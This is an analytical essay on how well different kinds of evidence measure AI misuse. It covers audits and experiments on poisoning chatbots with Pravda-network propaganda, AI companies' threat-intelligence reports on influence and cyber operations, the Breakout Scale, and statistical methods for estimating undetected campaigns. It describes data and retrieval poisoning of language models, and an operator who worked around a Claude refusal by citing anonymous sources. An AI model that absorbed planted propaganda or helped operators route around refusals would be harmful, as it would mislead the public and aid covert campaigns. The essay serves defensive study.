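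Both audits used chatbots that could search the web, so neither is strictly a test of data poisoning. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited an article dated two weeks before the report came out. It must have retrieved that article, because its developer could hardly have trained a model on it and released that model in time. NewsGuard writes of the network infiltrating "retrieved data", but then discusses the saturation of training data as though the audit's results applied to both.

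### Newer audits

Results from later audits range from reassuring to alarming, depending largely on the questions used. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only questions about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media don't. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

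Those rates include answers that named the source or warned that the claim was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers). Even these lower figures apply to a deliberately difficult set of questions.

GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Before the block, these sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers. Afterwards, they appeared for only one. The number of answers agreeing with the claim barely differed, at 10 and 13. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but the claims may also be reaching Claude through sites that are not on the list.

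The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one answer in six supported the claims and 52% refuted them. Demos calls the technique "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, the method AI answer engines use. Demos therefore places the problem in the retrieval step, and the evidence from the other audits also points there.

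### What would show poisoning in the wild

To establish that someone poisoned a real model, investigators would need to show that the suspect data was in its training set, that it changed the model's behaviour, and that somebody planted it for that purpose.

Dated copies of datasets can help with the first of these. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, which many developers use for training, and found that the number of archived pages from the network's English site grew from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. Wikipedia is another possible route. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages.

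The 40,000 pages are not directly comparable to the 250 documents that were enough in the laboratory. Those 250 taught the models to respond to a trigger, whereas stories about the war in Ukraine compete with a great deal of other reporting. Developers also filter Common Crawl before training on it. A count of archived pages therefore doesn't support DFRLab's claim that the material will "almost certainly" skew future models.

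DFRLab also looked for signs that a model had learned from propaganda. It gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model without the usual fine-tuning, and checked whether the model completed the rest. The results were mixed:

- The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
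- It did not reproduce material from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from the site.
- DFRLab could not test the Pravda network this way, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

If a model can reproduce an article, that is strong evidence that the text was in its training data. It is much weaker evidence that the article influenced the model's answers, since a model can reproduce a false article and still answer a question on the subject correctly. The failure to reproduce Doppelgänger material doesn't prove that it was absent from the training data, because models memorise only part of that data.

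The best test of influence would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the suspect material and one without it, and ask both the same questions. Graf and colleagues did this with small models and text they had written themselves. Only a developer with the data and a great deal of computing power could do it for a large model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model trained on data from which the Pravda network's sites had been removed. Training a second version without that filter would complete the comparison.

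Evidence of intent has to come from people or documents. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remark shows that the idea was circulating, but not why the Pravda network's operators publish what they do.

*Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. According to one plan for Germany, the operation had created 200,000 web pages, and its target was to use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. Baker and Bengani used old internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the leak had existed.

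The files are good evidence that a state-backed contractor wants to influence AI systems, but they don't show that it succeeded. The word "train" could mean anything from getting content into a training set to feeding articles to a chatbot.

None of these studies, audits or leaks confirms that anyone has changed a released model's behaviour by deliberately planting training data. The RT article probably comes closest, because a real model learned state propaganda from it. But RT published it for human readers, as it does thousands of others, and nobody has shown that the model's answers about Ukraine would be different without it.

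## Threat intelligence: what AI companies see of campaigns

The leaked Moscow files were useful because they recorded an operator's plans in the operator's own words. AI companies see similar material fairly often, because people who run covert campaigns ask models to draft their plans, translate their messages to victims and polish their reports to superiors. A company's investigators can therefore watch a campaign while its operators are still building it, but social networks usually see it only once the material is circulating.

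Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, training a model on Claude's output without permission). An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinions or decisions, usually by someone who hides their role. These are not typical cases, so readers can't infer from their mix which kinds of misuse are most common.

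### From a first signal to a ban

An investigation usually starts with an automated alert, a pattern in a tool such as Clio, or an outside tip. Investigators then look for other accounts that the same people control. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes this step unusually clearly. Users who were probably in China had used several ChatGPT accounts to generate comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs. OpenAI named this operation "Tech and Tariffs". Separately, a group of accounts on X was falsely claiming that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data.

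None of the accounts in the second group seemed to have posted anything written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI's own records did not connect them to the first group. But some of them had reposted text from the tariff operation, and accounts from both groups had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. OpenAI concluded that the two groups probably belonged to one network. It also found images in common with an operation it had exposed the year before, but said this was not enough to establish a connection.

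Next, investigators try to find the output outside the company's platform. An exact match is strong evidence, as when the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa posted text on X that was identical to something Claude had written. Often the match is only partial. On several channels, Anthropic found videos resembling the Bangladeshi fake-news operator's output, but it couldn't identify the channels that had published all of it.

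Outsiders can sometimes confirm a deception. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts promoting a think tank linked to a Russian influence operation. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of the researchers the think tank listed said the affiliation was false.

Scam victims are harder to find, because the fraud takes place in private messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports on their targets, which suggested they were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and people who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate. The evidence was better for a second scam, in which fake law firms offered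 to recover money people had lost to fraud. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms had publicly warned about it, which confirms that the scam was active but not how much money it took.

Attribution means deciding who is behind an operation, and careful investigators state how confident they are. The people behind three Iranian operations made this easier because, although they hid their locations, they repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude. Anthropic says with "high confidence" that four other accounts were supplying Russian state media. OpenAI was more cautious about the tariff operation. It noted language typical of China's public security system but could not establish exactly which institution the operators belonged to.

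Two cases involving Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, show how much attributions can vary in strength. Anthropic concluded that a man in the Central African Republic was Politology's local media coordinator, partly because outside investigators had independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. OpenAI found that Russian operators in Latin America had asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. They may have worked for it, competed with it or wanted a job there, and OpenAI sensibly did not attribute the operation to any particular agency.

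NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* notes that most public attributions depend on platforms' data. Without that data, outsiders usually can't repeat the analysis. The paper also notes that most takedowns name proxies instead of governments, which fits the recent cases well. Anthropic traced two influence operations to commercial firms, one in France and one in Turkey, and OpenAI traced one to a private Chinese technology company that probably worked for provincial governments.

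The company then bans the accounts and shares indicators, which are traces such as web domains and account names that others can search for. It also uses what it learns to improve its detectors. Updating the detectors is good for security, but it makes trends harder to measure because the company is looking for slightly different things each year.

### The 70 news sites

Anthropic found the account used for the French network of fake news sites during its ongoing work on influence operations. Each request was for a finished web page of an exact length, with three or four links to other articles on the same site. This rigid format suits a program that publishes articles automatically.

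The sites shared hosting under a single deployment identifier, which linked them to one operator account. The journalists named in the bylines did not exist. Each site had a matching account on X, and at least 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. Most of the fake accounts were created in June and July 2025, when the operator was also registering the domains.

Anthropic identified the agency behind the network as LKM Company but could not determine who was paying it. The network's changes of slant suggest that the agency had several clients, and Anthropic saw signs that at least one had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The evidence for that stake is mixed. The Congolese news page was the most shared in the network, and most of the fake followers in the first few weeks had ties to the country. But Anthropic describes the focus on Congo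 as heavy, when the 318 articles about it were less than 4% of the total.

The network published at least 8,913 articles, roughly 127 per site, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. The Congolese page's popularity is poor evidence of an audience because so many of its followers were fake.

Anthropic says it disrupted the operation early, before it could build a real audience. But the sites were publishing coordinated articles by 11 September 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network had at least eleven weeks to find readers and apparently found very few. This is some evidence that it was failing on its own, although a new site can easily take longer than that to rank well in search results.

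### A radio station in Bangui

The man Anthropic linked to Politology was working in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. He used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station, and instructed it to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. He also had Claude draft staff contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and score employees' articles to help decide whom to fire. Claude refused his most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. He then attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

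Anthropic started its review after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. This is worrying because the operation was producing content every day and reached far more real people than the French network did. Most of the material looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, so there may have been little for an automated system to flag. The outside investigators knew who owned the station and who worked there.

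The station also explains the difference in reach. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group created and funded it in 2017, years before Claude existed. The French agency had to attract readers to 70 unknown websites, while the operator in Bangui already had the station's listeners. If he had lost access to Claude on the first day, the station would presumably have kept broadcasting Russian propaganda, perhaps with more staff or less material.

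Anthropic reports that most of the content in its nine influence cases got little or no authentic engagement, and that reach was widest where state media distributed the content. OpenAI found a similar difference within a single operation: some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. It concluded that the popularity of the posting account probably mattered more than the use of AI.

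### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate the spread of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published in 2020. Ben Nimmo explains in *The Breakout Scale* that he wanted a measure investigators could apply as soon as they discovered an operation, using evidence that others could check. The scale is therefore based on where the material has travelled. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as a way to assess impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour.

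Nimmo is now principal investigator at OpenAI, so he and his colleagues apply his scale to their own company's cases. In October 2026, they gave their highest ratings so far to two operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few of the company's earlier cases had been rated above one or two.

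"Dark Clark", the Russian operation in Latin America, ran a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center, with an invented leader named Mia Clark. The other operation, "Bogus Bylines", was Iranian and used at least seven fake journalists to place almost 100 articles with about a dozen online outlets.

| Category | What it requires | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs" |
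| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The French news sites; a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysia |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Bangladeshi fake news; three Iranian state-aligned operations |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up | The radio station in Bangui; "Bogus Bylines" |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark" |
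| Six | A policy response, other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of these |

OpenAI's June report also covered an operation that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. CyberScoop reports ratings of one and two for the two June campaigns, which puts the data-centre campaign in Category Two. CyberScoop also notes that OpenAI is not a neutral party, because it has sought large sums to build data centres itself. The tariff network had also attacked OpenAI directly. OpenAI's low ratings make it less likely that it was exaggerating the threat for its own benefit.

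The categories leave room for judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it said it had no evidence that they had reached an audience beyond the accounts carrying them. The French network was also on more than one platform without a wider audience, but Anthropic put it in Category Two. The difference seems to depend on whether the Bangladeshi channels counted as separate communities, and Anthropic hadn't identified all of those channels.

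Ratings can also change when new facts emerge. In 2024, OpenAI put a Russian operation it called "Stop News" in Category Three, mainly because the operation appeared to have partnered with British websites. Viginum, the French agency that exposed the Pravda network, and other researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictitious, and that the operators had added material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category Two. OpenAI's investigators had misjudged the impact even though they could see the operators' requests, and the correction depended on outside researchers who examined the websites.

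### What a category leaves out

The scale ranks operations by the route their material took, not by how many people it reached. One YouTube channel in the "Stop News" operation had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, yet the operation is in Category Two because OpenAI saw no sign that other people or media had passed the videos on. The fake Iranian journalists are in Category Four because real outlets published them, although the outlets were small or medium-sized and the articles often drew few comments. Quite possibly, more people saw the videos than the articles. But view counts are not a reliable alternative, because they can be faked. The Malaysian operation's software had a setting for how many artificial views to give each post, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account.

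The numbers also only show the order of the categories. Category Four is not twice as harmful as Category Two, and an average of several ratings would mean very little.

A more serious problem is that the scale doesn't account for what people would have done without the operation. Suppose a false story reaches 100,000 voters and 52,000 of them vote for the party it favours. If 51,900 would have done so anyway, the story changed 100 votes, but if all 52,000 would have, it changed none. The scale puts the operation in the same category either way.

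Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026), in *Maps Without Destinations*, argue that a rigorous measure of influence requires this comparison. They say that views, shares and repeated narratives describe the information environment, and are evidence of influence only when they help estimate a change in behaviour. They cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's review of 49 field experiments on American election campaigning, whose best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was close to zero. If open campaigning by real candidates has so little effect, a few thousand views of a covert video probably have less. But covert operations often have other aims that the review did not test, such as spreading doubt or discouraging people from acting.

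This standard is hard to meet. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin also cite a 2012 study of 61 million Facebook users, which found that social messages could affect real voting. An experiment like that needs a comparison group that doesn't get the message, and nobody sets one up for a covert operation. Investigators therefore have to choose between a crude measure they can apply now and a better one they mostly can't. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compared six ways of assessing disinformation and found that all of them involve some speculation about cause and effect. Only two, the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own index, came with clear instructions for making the assessment. The Breakout Scale seems adequate for deciding which operation to investigate first, but it's a poor basis for claiming that an operation changed minds.

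In the Category Five case, "Dark Clark" circulated a fake recording of an employee at Bolivia's state water company saying that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it, which is good evidence that officials took the rumour seriously, and much better evidence than a count of shares. But the denial doesn't establish how many people believed the recording or acted on it, and it may have brought the rumour to new listeners.

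A high rating also does not measure what AI contributed. OpenAI thinks the Social Research Center's Latin American employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced mostly original content. The most successful operation OpenAI has reported thus relied heavily on hired people. DiResta (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writing that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they affect public opinion is still in question.

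Finally, some operations don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral and works badly for those that build relationships or join a community. In one of Anthropic's cases, an operator cloned an activist's account and used it to talk to the activist's contacts inside Iran. A few successful conversations could endanger lives without moving the operation above Category One. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with an operation it called "Vague Focus". It put the public part at the low end of Category Two but said there was too little evidence to assess the impact of the private approaches to individuals.

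### Removing an operation before it has a result

A company that finds an operation early will normally stop it, so no one can measure how successful it would have been. Suppose a network of fake news sites needs six months to attract readers, and the company bans the operator after two. The network will get a low rating whether or not it would have succeeded. If the company stopped every operation this early, its reports would describe only failures, however dangerous the operations were.

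The ratings therefore partly measure how long an operation ran before removal. The Bangui operator was producing daily broadcasts, and "Dark Clark" was circulating false stories by March 2026, seven months before OpenAI published the case. Both had more time than an operation caught during planning. If companies stated each operation's age at removal along with its category, readers could compare operations that had run for similar periods.

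A company can't reasonably be asked to leave an operation running to get better data, but it can study what happens after a ban, which removes access to one model and leaves the operation's websites and social media accounts up until someone else acts. The best example is "Stop News". After OpenAI and Meta exposed it in 2024, its use of AI-generated images fell drastically, according to Viginum. But the operators returned to ChatGPT for text and video scripts, and used other companies' tools to make videos with an artificial newsreader. The exposure seems to have changed their methods without ending the operation. By August 2025 their main X account had only 172 followers, so a lack of interest may have limited them more than the ban did.

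### Speed, scale and depth

For cyber operations, Anthropic goes further and tries to assess uplift, judging it by speed, scale and depth. Its cases include plenty of detail on speed and scale. Criminals it associates with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. Another affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic doesn't define depth precisely, but it seems to mean how far into a target's systems and data an attacker can get, or how much specialist knowledge the attacker can draw on.

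Results are easier to measure for intrusions than for influence operations, because agents often carry out the intrusion themselves and leave a record of what they took. One attacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets. But there was no similar attacker working without the model to compare against, as there would be in a controlled trial. Anthropic relies instead on its investigators' view that, even a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people.

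That is the informed judgement of people who study attackers, and for the fastest cases it is hard to believe that AI made no difference. It doesn't quantify the difference, though, and it is becoming less clear whether to compare these attackers with attackers who lack Claude or with attackers who lack any AI. Anthropic reports that anyone can now download programs that reproduce much of the software these attackers built around its models. An attacker who lost access to Claude could probably use such a program with a different model, so Claude's own contribution may be much smaller than that of AI in general. Anthropic also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, which suggests that AI mostly saved the attackers labour.

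### The 832 banned accounts

Analysing a larger set of cases avoids some of the problems of choosing the most striking ones. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified 13,873 observed actions using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

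The 832 accounts are not a random sample either. Anthropic banned more, and the researchers kept only those with enough detail to classify. An account banned after one suspicious request would presumably have left too little detail, so the sample probably leans towards people who got further. The researchers also treat each account as a separate actor, although one person can have many accounts, as the Bangladeshi operator did.

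Each account got a risk score from 0 to 100 based on how threatening the actor seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. The score adds these parts, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a zero in any factor makes the whole risk zero. For example, suppose a curious beginner accidentally gets a model to write a dangerous self-spreading program, and the parts are 0 for the actor, 90 for the model's contribution and 60 for potential impact. With equal weights, averaging these invented numbers gives 50, while multiplying them gives zero.

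Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts deserve attention, since nobody would want to ignore that program. But the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. An account can get a high score without having harmed anyone.

The most prominent result is that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that improved detection may have contributed. The dataset had about 0.50 higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first half and about 1.28 in the second. If the true mix of attackers stayed the same, improved detection would explain the whole rise only if it made higher-risk accounts about 2.5 times as likely as before, relative to low-risk ones, to end up in the dataset.

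A change that large within a year seems unlikely, though not impossible for a company that was improving its tools for finding dangerous users. A relative improvement of 1.5 times is more plausible, and would have raised the share from 33.5% to 43% without any change in the attackers. In that case, better detection would account for a little over two fifths of the increase. A modest rise in scores could also increase the share above a cutoff a lot if many accounts were just below it.

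Guru and colleagues offer a second reason to think the change is real. Phishing became less common in the dataset, while activities that imply the attacker had already got in, such as listing the accounts on a network and automatically extracting data, became more common. This supports their view, but better detection of intrusions would produce the same pattern. They also say that a growing number of people use AI for cyber operations, but a changing share of selected accounts can't establish that.

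They found only a weak link between technical skill and risk. They removed skill from the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself, then calculated a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this gives 0.08, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used was about as weakly linked to risk, with a correlation of 0.27.

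The strongest marker of risk was using AI for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Part of this difference may come from the scoring method, which gives such techniques a high weight.

Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers who get the most uplift from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. This may be true, but the risk score does not measure uplift, since an expert who delegates an intrusion to Claude could get a high score for something they could have done alone. The correlation also applies only to people Anthropic caught. If the best attackers tend to avoid detection or use their own models, the dataset lacks many of the accounts needed to show how skill and risk are related in general.

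### Outside one company's view

The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write 1,500 image descriptions, and another company's model probably turned them into pictures. OpenAI could not determine which tools had produced the "Stop News" videos. When operators divide the work like this, each company may misjudge the whole campaign.

Detailed public reports help AI companies recognise actors who have also misused other companies' models. In 2025, OpenAI realised that an operation Anthropic had just exposed was the work of an actor OpenAI had banned the year before, and it credited Anthropic's report for the connection. But this works only between companies that investigate misuse and publish what they find.

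The reports also leave out people who misused a company's models without being caught. Only one of the September 2026 cases, a case of distillation, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic says its safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, which may well explain why it found so few cases. But it could also have found so few because some misuse escaped notice, as the Bangui operation did until the tip. Estimating how much misuse goes undetected requires other kinds of evidence.

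Open-weight models are the largest gap, and what is known about their use in influence operations comes partly from luck. OpenAI's February report describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, which a test of the model would have counted as a success. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit some status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports also described a much larger effort involving at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI learned about those models only because the user asked for help editing the reports.

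## How much each kind of evidence proves

The status reports about the campaign against Japan's prime minister are strong evidence that at least one operator ran open-weight models on its own computers, but very weak evidence of how many others do. One well-documented case can show that a misuse is possible, but not whether AI added anything, how common the misuse is, or how much harm it does.

The table shows how well each method answers these four questions, assuming the study is well run. "None" means the method has no bearing on the question.

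| Method | Can it be done? | Does AI add anything? | How common is it? | How much harm results? | Main threat to the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model alone | Strong | Weak | None | None | No victim, defence or comparison group |
| Uplift trials | Strong | Strong | None | Weak | Few participants, none of them criminals |
| Phishing experiments | Strong | Strong | None | Weak | A click is not a loss |
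| Detectors run on emails or web pages | Strong | None | Strong | None | Detector errors and an untypical corpus |
| Audits of search engines and chatbots | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Results depend on the choice of questions |
| Poisoning experiments | Moderate | Does not apply | None | Weak | Researchers bypass crawlers and filters |
| Threat intelligence | Strong | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Investigators see only what they catch |
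| Fraud loss statistics | None | None | Weak | Moderate | Unreported losses and no record of AI's role |

No method gives strong evidence of both what AI adds and how much harm results. Analysts can combine methods, for instance by multiplying AI's share of spam by the relative click rate of AI emails. But the share comes from one security company's customers and the click rate from the staff of one university. Nobody knows whether either figure holds for the other group.

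How well combining methods works depends on the setting. Lai and colleagues distinguish controlled systems, such as a hospital or a court, from sprawling ones, such as a democracy. A hospital keeps records, and researchers can list most of the things that affect its patients' health. A voter's opinion has far more causes, and an experiment that shows people one piece of content leaves out nearly all of them. Combining methods should therefore work better for payment fraud, which is closer to the hospital case, than for disinformation, which is closer to the voter case.

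### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding supports a claim:

likelihood ratio = probability of the finding if the claim is true / probability of the finding if the claim is false

The odds of the claim after the finding equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the finding leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a company publishes twice as many misuse cases this year as last year. Either misuse grew, or misuse stayed level and only the company's detection improved. Say that a doubling has a probability of 0.6 if misuse grew and 0.4 if only detection improved. The ratio is 1.5, so someone who began with even odds should move to odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Someone who began at 20% should move to 27%. (The two probabilities add up to one only by coincidence. With 0.06 and 0.04, the doubling would be more surprising but exactly as informative.)

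Ten percentage points is a small shift, though the headline would probably be dramatic. The company could produce much better evidence by running last year's detector on this year's conversations. The probability that the old detector would also find twice as many cases might be 0.5 if misuse had grown and 0.05 if only detection had improved. That result would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise the probability of growth in misuse from 50% to 91%.

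Findings of no effect can be equally weak evidence. The trial of laboratory novices had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the chance of a non-significant result was 64% even if the models doubled the odds. If the models made no difference, that chance was about 95%. A non-significant result therefore favours "no difference" over "a doubling" by a ratio of 0.95 / 0.64, or about 1.5, the same as in the invented example. The actual counts are somewhat better evidence, with a ratio of roughly 2.4, because the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it.

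The post on X in which Sputnik Africa repeated Claude's text word for word is much stronger evidence. Identical text would be very unlikely if the outlet had no connection with the Claude account, so the likelihood ratio is probably in the hundreds or more. That is enough to convince almost anyone of where the text came from. The ratio is about 1 for whether the post influenced any readers, because the match would be equally likely whether or not it did.

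Likelihood ratios from independent findings multiply. If three companies each reported a doubling, and each report had a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 3.4, which would raise a 50% probability to 77%. But if all three had improved their detectors after reading the same research, the second and third reports would add very little evidence.

### "Few known campaigns reach an audience, so AI misuse does little harm"

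This argument has three premises:

1. Few known campaigns reach a real audience.
2. The campaigns that nobody has found are similar.
3. A campaign without an audience does little harm.

Good evidence supports the claim that few known campaigns reach an audience. Most of Anthropic's influence cases drew little authentic engagement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a figure of around 1% for the AI-generated share of social media content flagged as misleading, though this depends on somebody recognising the AI content. Low reach could also result from companies removing operations before they can grow. The best evidence against this explanation is that some operations, such as "Stop News", had plenty of time and still attracted few followers on X.

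The claim that undiscovered campaigns are similar is harder to defend, because a skilled operator is presumably better at both winning an audience and hiding. A defender could reply that a story reaching millions of people gives journalists and rivals many chances to investigate it, so successful campaigns should be more likely than failures to come to light. This is a good argument that the material itself will be noticed, but a large audience doesn't help much in establishing who produced the material or whether a model wrote it. Radio Lengo Songo broadcast in public every day, and Anthropic still needed a tip to find the Claude account behind some of its programmes.

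The argument that a campaign needs an audience to do harm applies only to operations that try to persuade the public. Some crimes need very few readers. Business email compromise needs one, and the operator who cloned an activist's account needed only a few contacts inside Iran. The evidence supports fairly well the narrower conclusion that most of the AI-assisted influence operations exposed so far probably changed few minds, but it has almost no bearing on fraud or hacking.

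### "Reports keep growing, so misuse is growing"

Reports are certainly growing. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, has recorded a large rise since 2021 in incidents involving AI-generated content. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = cases of misuse × share of cases that anyone reports × reports per reported case

The argument works only if the share of cases reported and the number of reports per case have not risen enough to explain the growth.

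*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws largely on news coverage, held 5,499 reports about 1,366 separate incidents, or about four reports per incident. If journalists wrote twice as much about each incident, the number of reports would double without any new incidents. Counting incidents instead solves this problem, but incidents vary enormously in size. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, gives a coordinated malware campaign one record however many victims it had.

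Nobody knows how the share of cases reported has changed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper about insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports and that companies investing in detection find more violations, but that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that growing underreporting outweighs the extra attention in the AI Incident Database, in which case misuse is rising faster than the reports. This is the best reply to the claim that the trend only reflects better detection, but it remains an unmeasured suspicion.

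Another problem with a count of banned accounts is that it includes harm the company prevented. Suppose 1,000 accounts abuse a model each year, and the company bans 200 of them in the first year and 400 in the second. Its published figure doubles, while the number of accounts that continue the abuse falls from 800 to 600.

The best evidence that misuse is growing comes from user numbers rather than reports of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year before. If the same share of users had bad intentions in both years, misuse would have grown 3.5-fold, so it is very probably growing. Crime isn't necessarily growing at the same rate, since many of the malicious users may be criminals who have switched from older tools. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's count of phishing sites, for example, barely rose between 2024 and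 2025.

### Estimating campaigns that nobody has found

When two investigators work separately, the overlap between their cases contains information about the cases that both of them missed. If they keep finding the same campaigns, there are probably few others. If they hardly ever do, there are probably many. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from a group that estimates deaths in armed conflicts from incomplete lists, gives the simplest formula:

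estimated total = A × B / M

Suppose one investigator finds 40 campaigns and another finds 30, with 10 in common. The second has found a quarter of the first one's campaigns. If the second has also found a quarter of all campaigns, there would be 120 in total. The two have found 60 between them, so another 60 would remain unseen.

With an overlap of only 10, chance affects the estimate so much that the true total could be anywhere from about 80 to 220, even under ideal conditions.

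Ideal conditions are also rare. The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, which fails if investigators share tips. Suppose the first investigator tells the second about 10 campaigns that the second would have missed. The second list grows to 40 and the overlap to 20, so the estimate falls to 40 × 40 / 20 = 80, although the true total is still 120. The tips make the second investigator's search look more thorough than it was. Conspicuous campaigns also lower the estimate, because both investigators tend to find them.

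Actors who use only one company's model make the estimate too high instead. Suppose the investigators are two AI companies. Of the 120 campaigns, 40 use only the first company's model, 40 use only the second's and 40 use both. Each company can see 80 campaigns and catches half of them, so each list has 40. On average, both companies will catch 10 of the campaigns that use both models, and the estimate is 40 × 40 / 10 = 160. If no campaign used both models, the lists would not overlap and the formula would divide by zero.

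Companies also invent their own names for the operations they find, which makes shared campaigns harder to recognise. If analysts missed five of the ten shared campaigns in the original example, the estimate would rise from 120 to 240. Campaigns run entirely on open-weight models may have no chance of appearing on either company's list, so analysts can't use the overlap to estimate how many there are.

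HRDAG deals with some of these problems by making separate estimates for groups of similar cases and by adding a third list, which lets statisticians model some of the dependence between lists. For AI misuse, the third list might come from a social network or a government agency such as Viginum. The estimate would still rest on an assumption about how unseen campaigns differ from known ones, and nobody can test that assumption using the known ones alone.

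*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied this method to ordinary phishing. It compared two lists of phishing sites over 80 days and estimated that they captured about 40% of scams but 80% of the blocks of internet addresses involved. The lists' estimated coverage therefore depended on whether one counted scams or address blocks.

Threat intelligence from different commercial vendors seems to overlap much less. *A different cup of TI* compared two leading vendors' lists of technical traces, such as attackers' web addresses. Even for 22 attackers both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. If two lists of 1,000 traces had 40 in common, the formula would give a total of 25,000. But if the vendors had different customers, their lists could overlap just as little even when the true total was far smaller.

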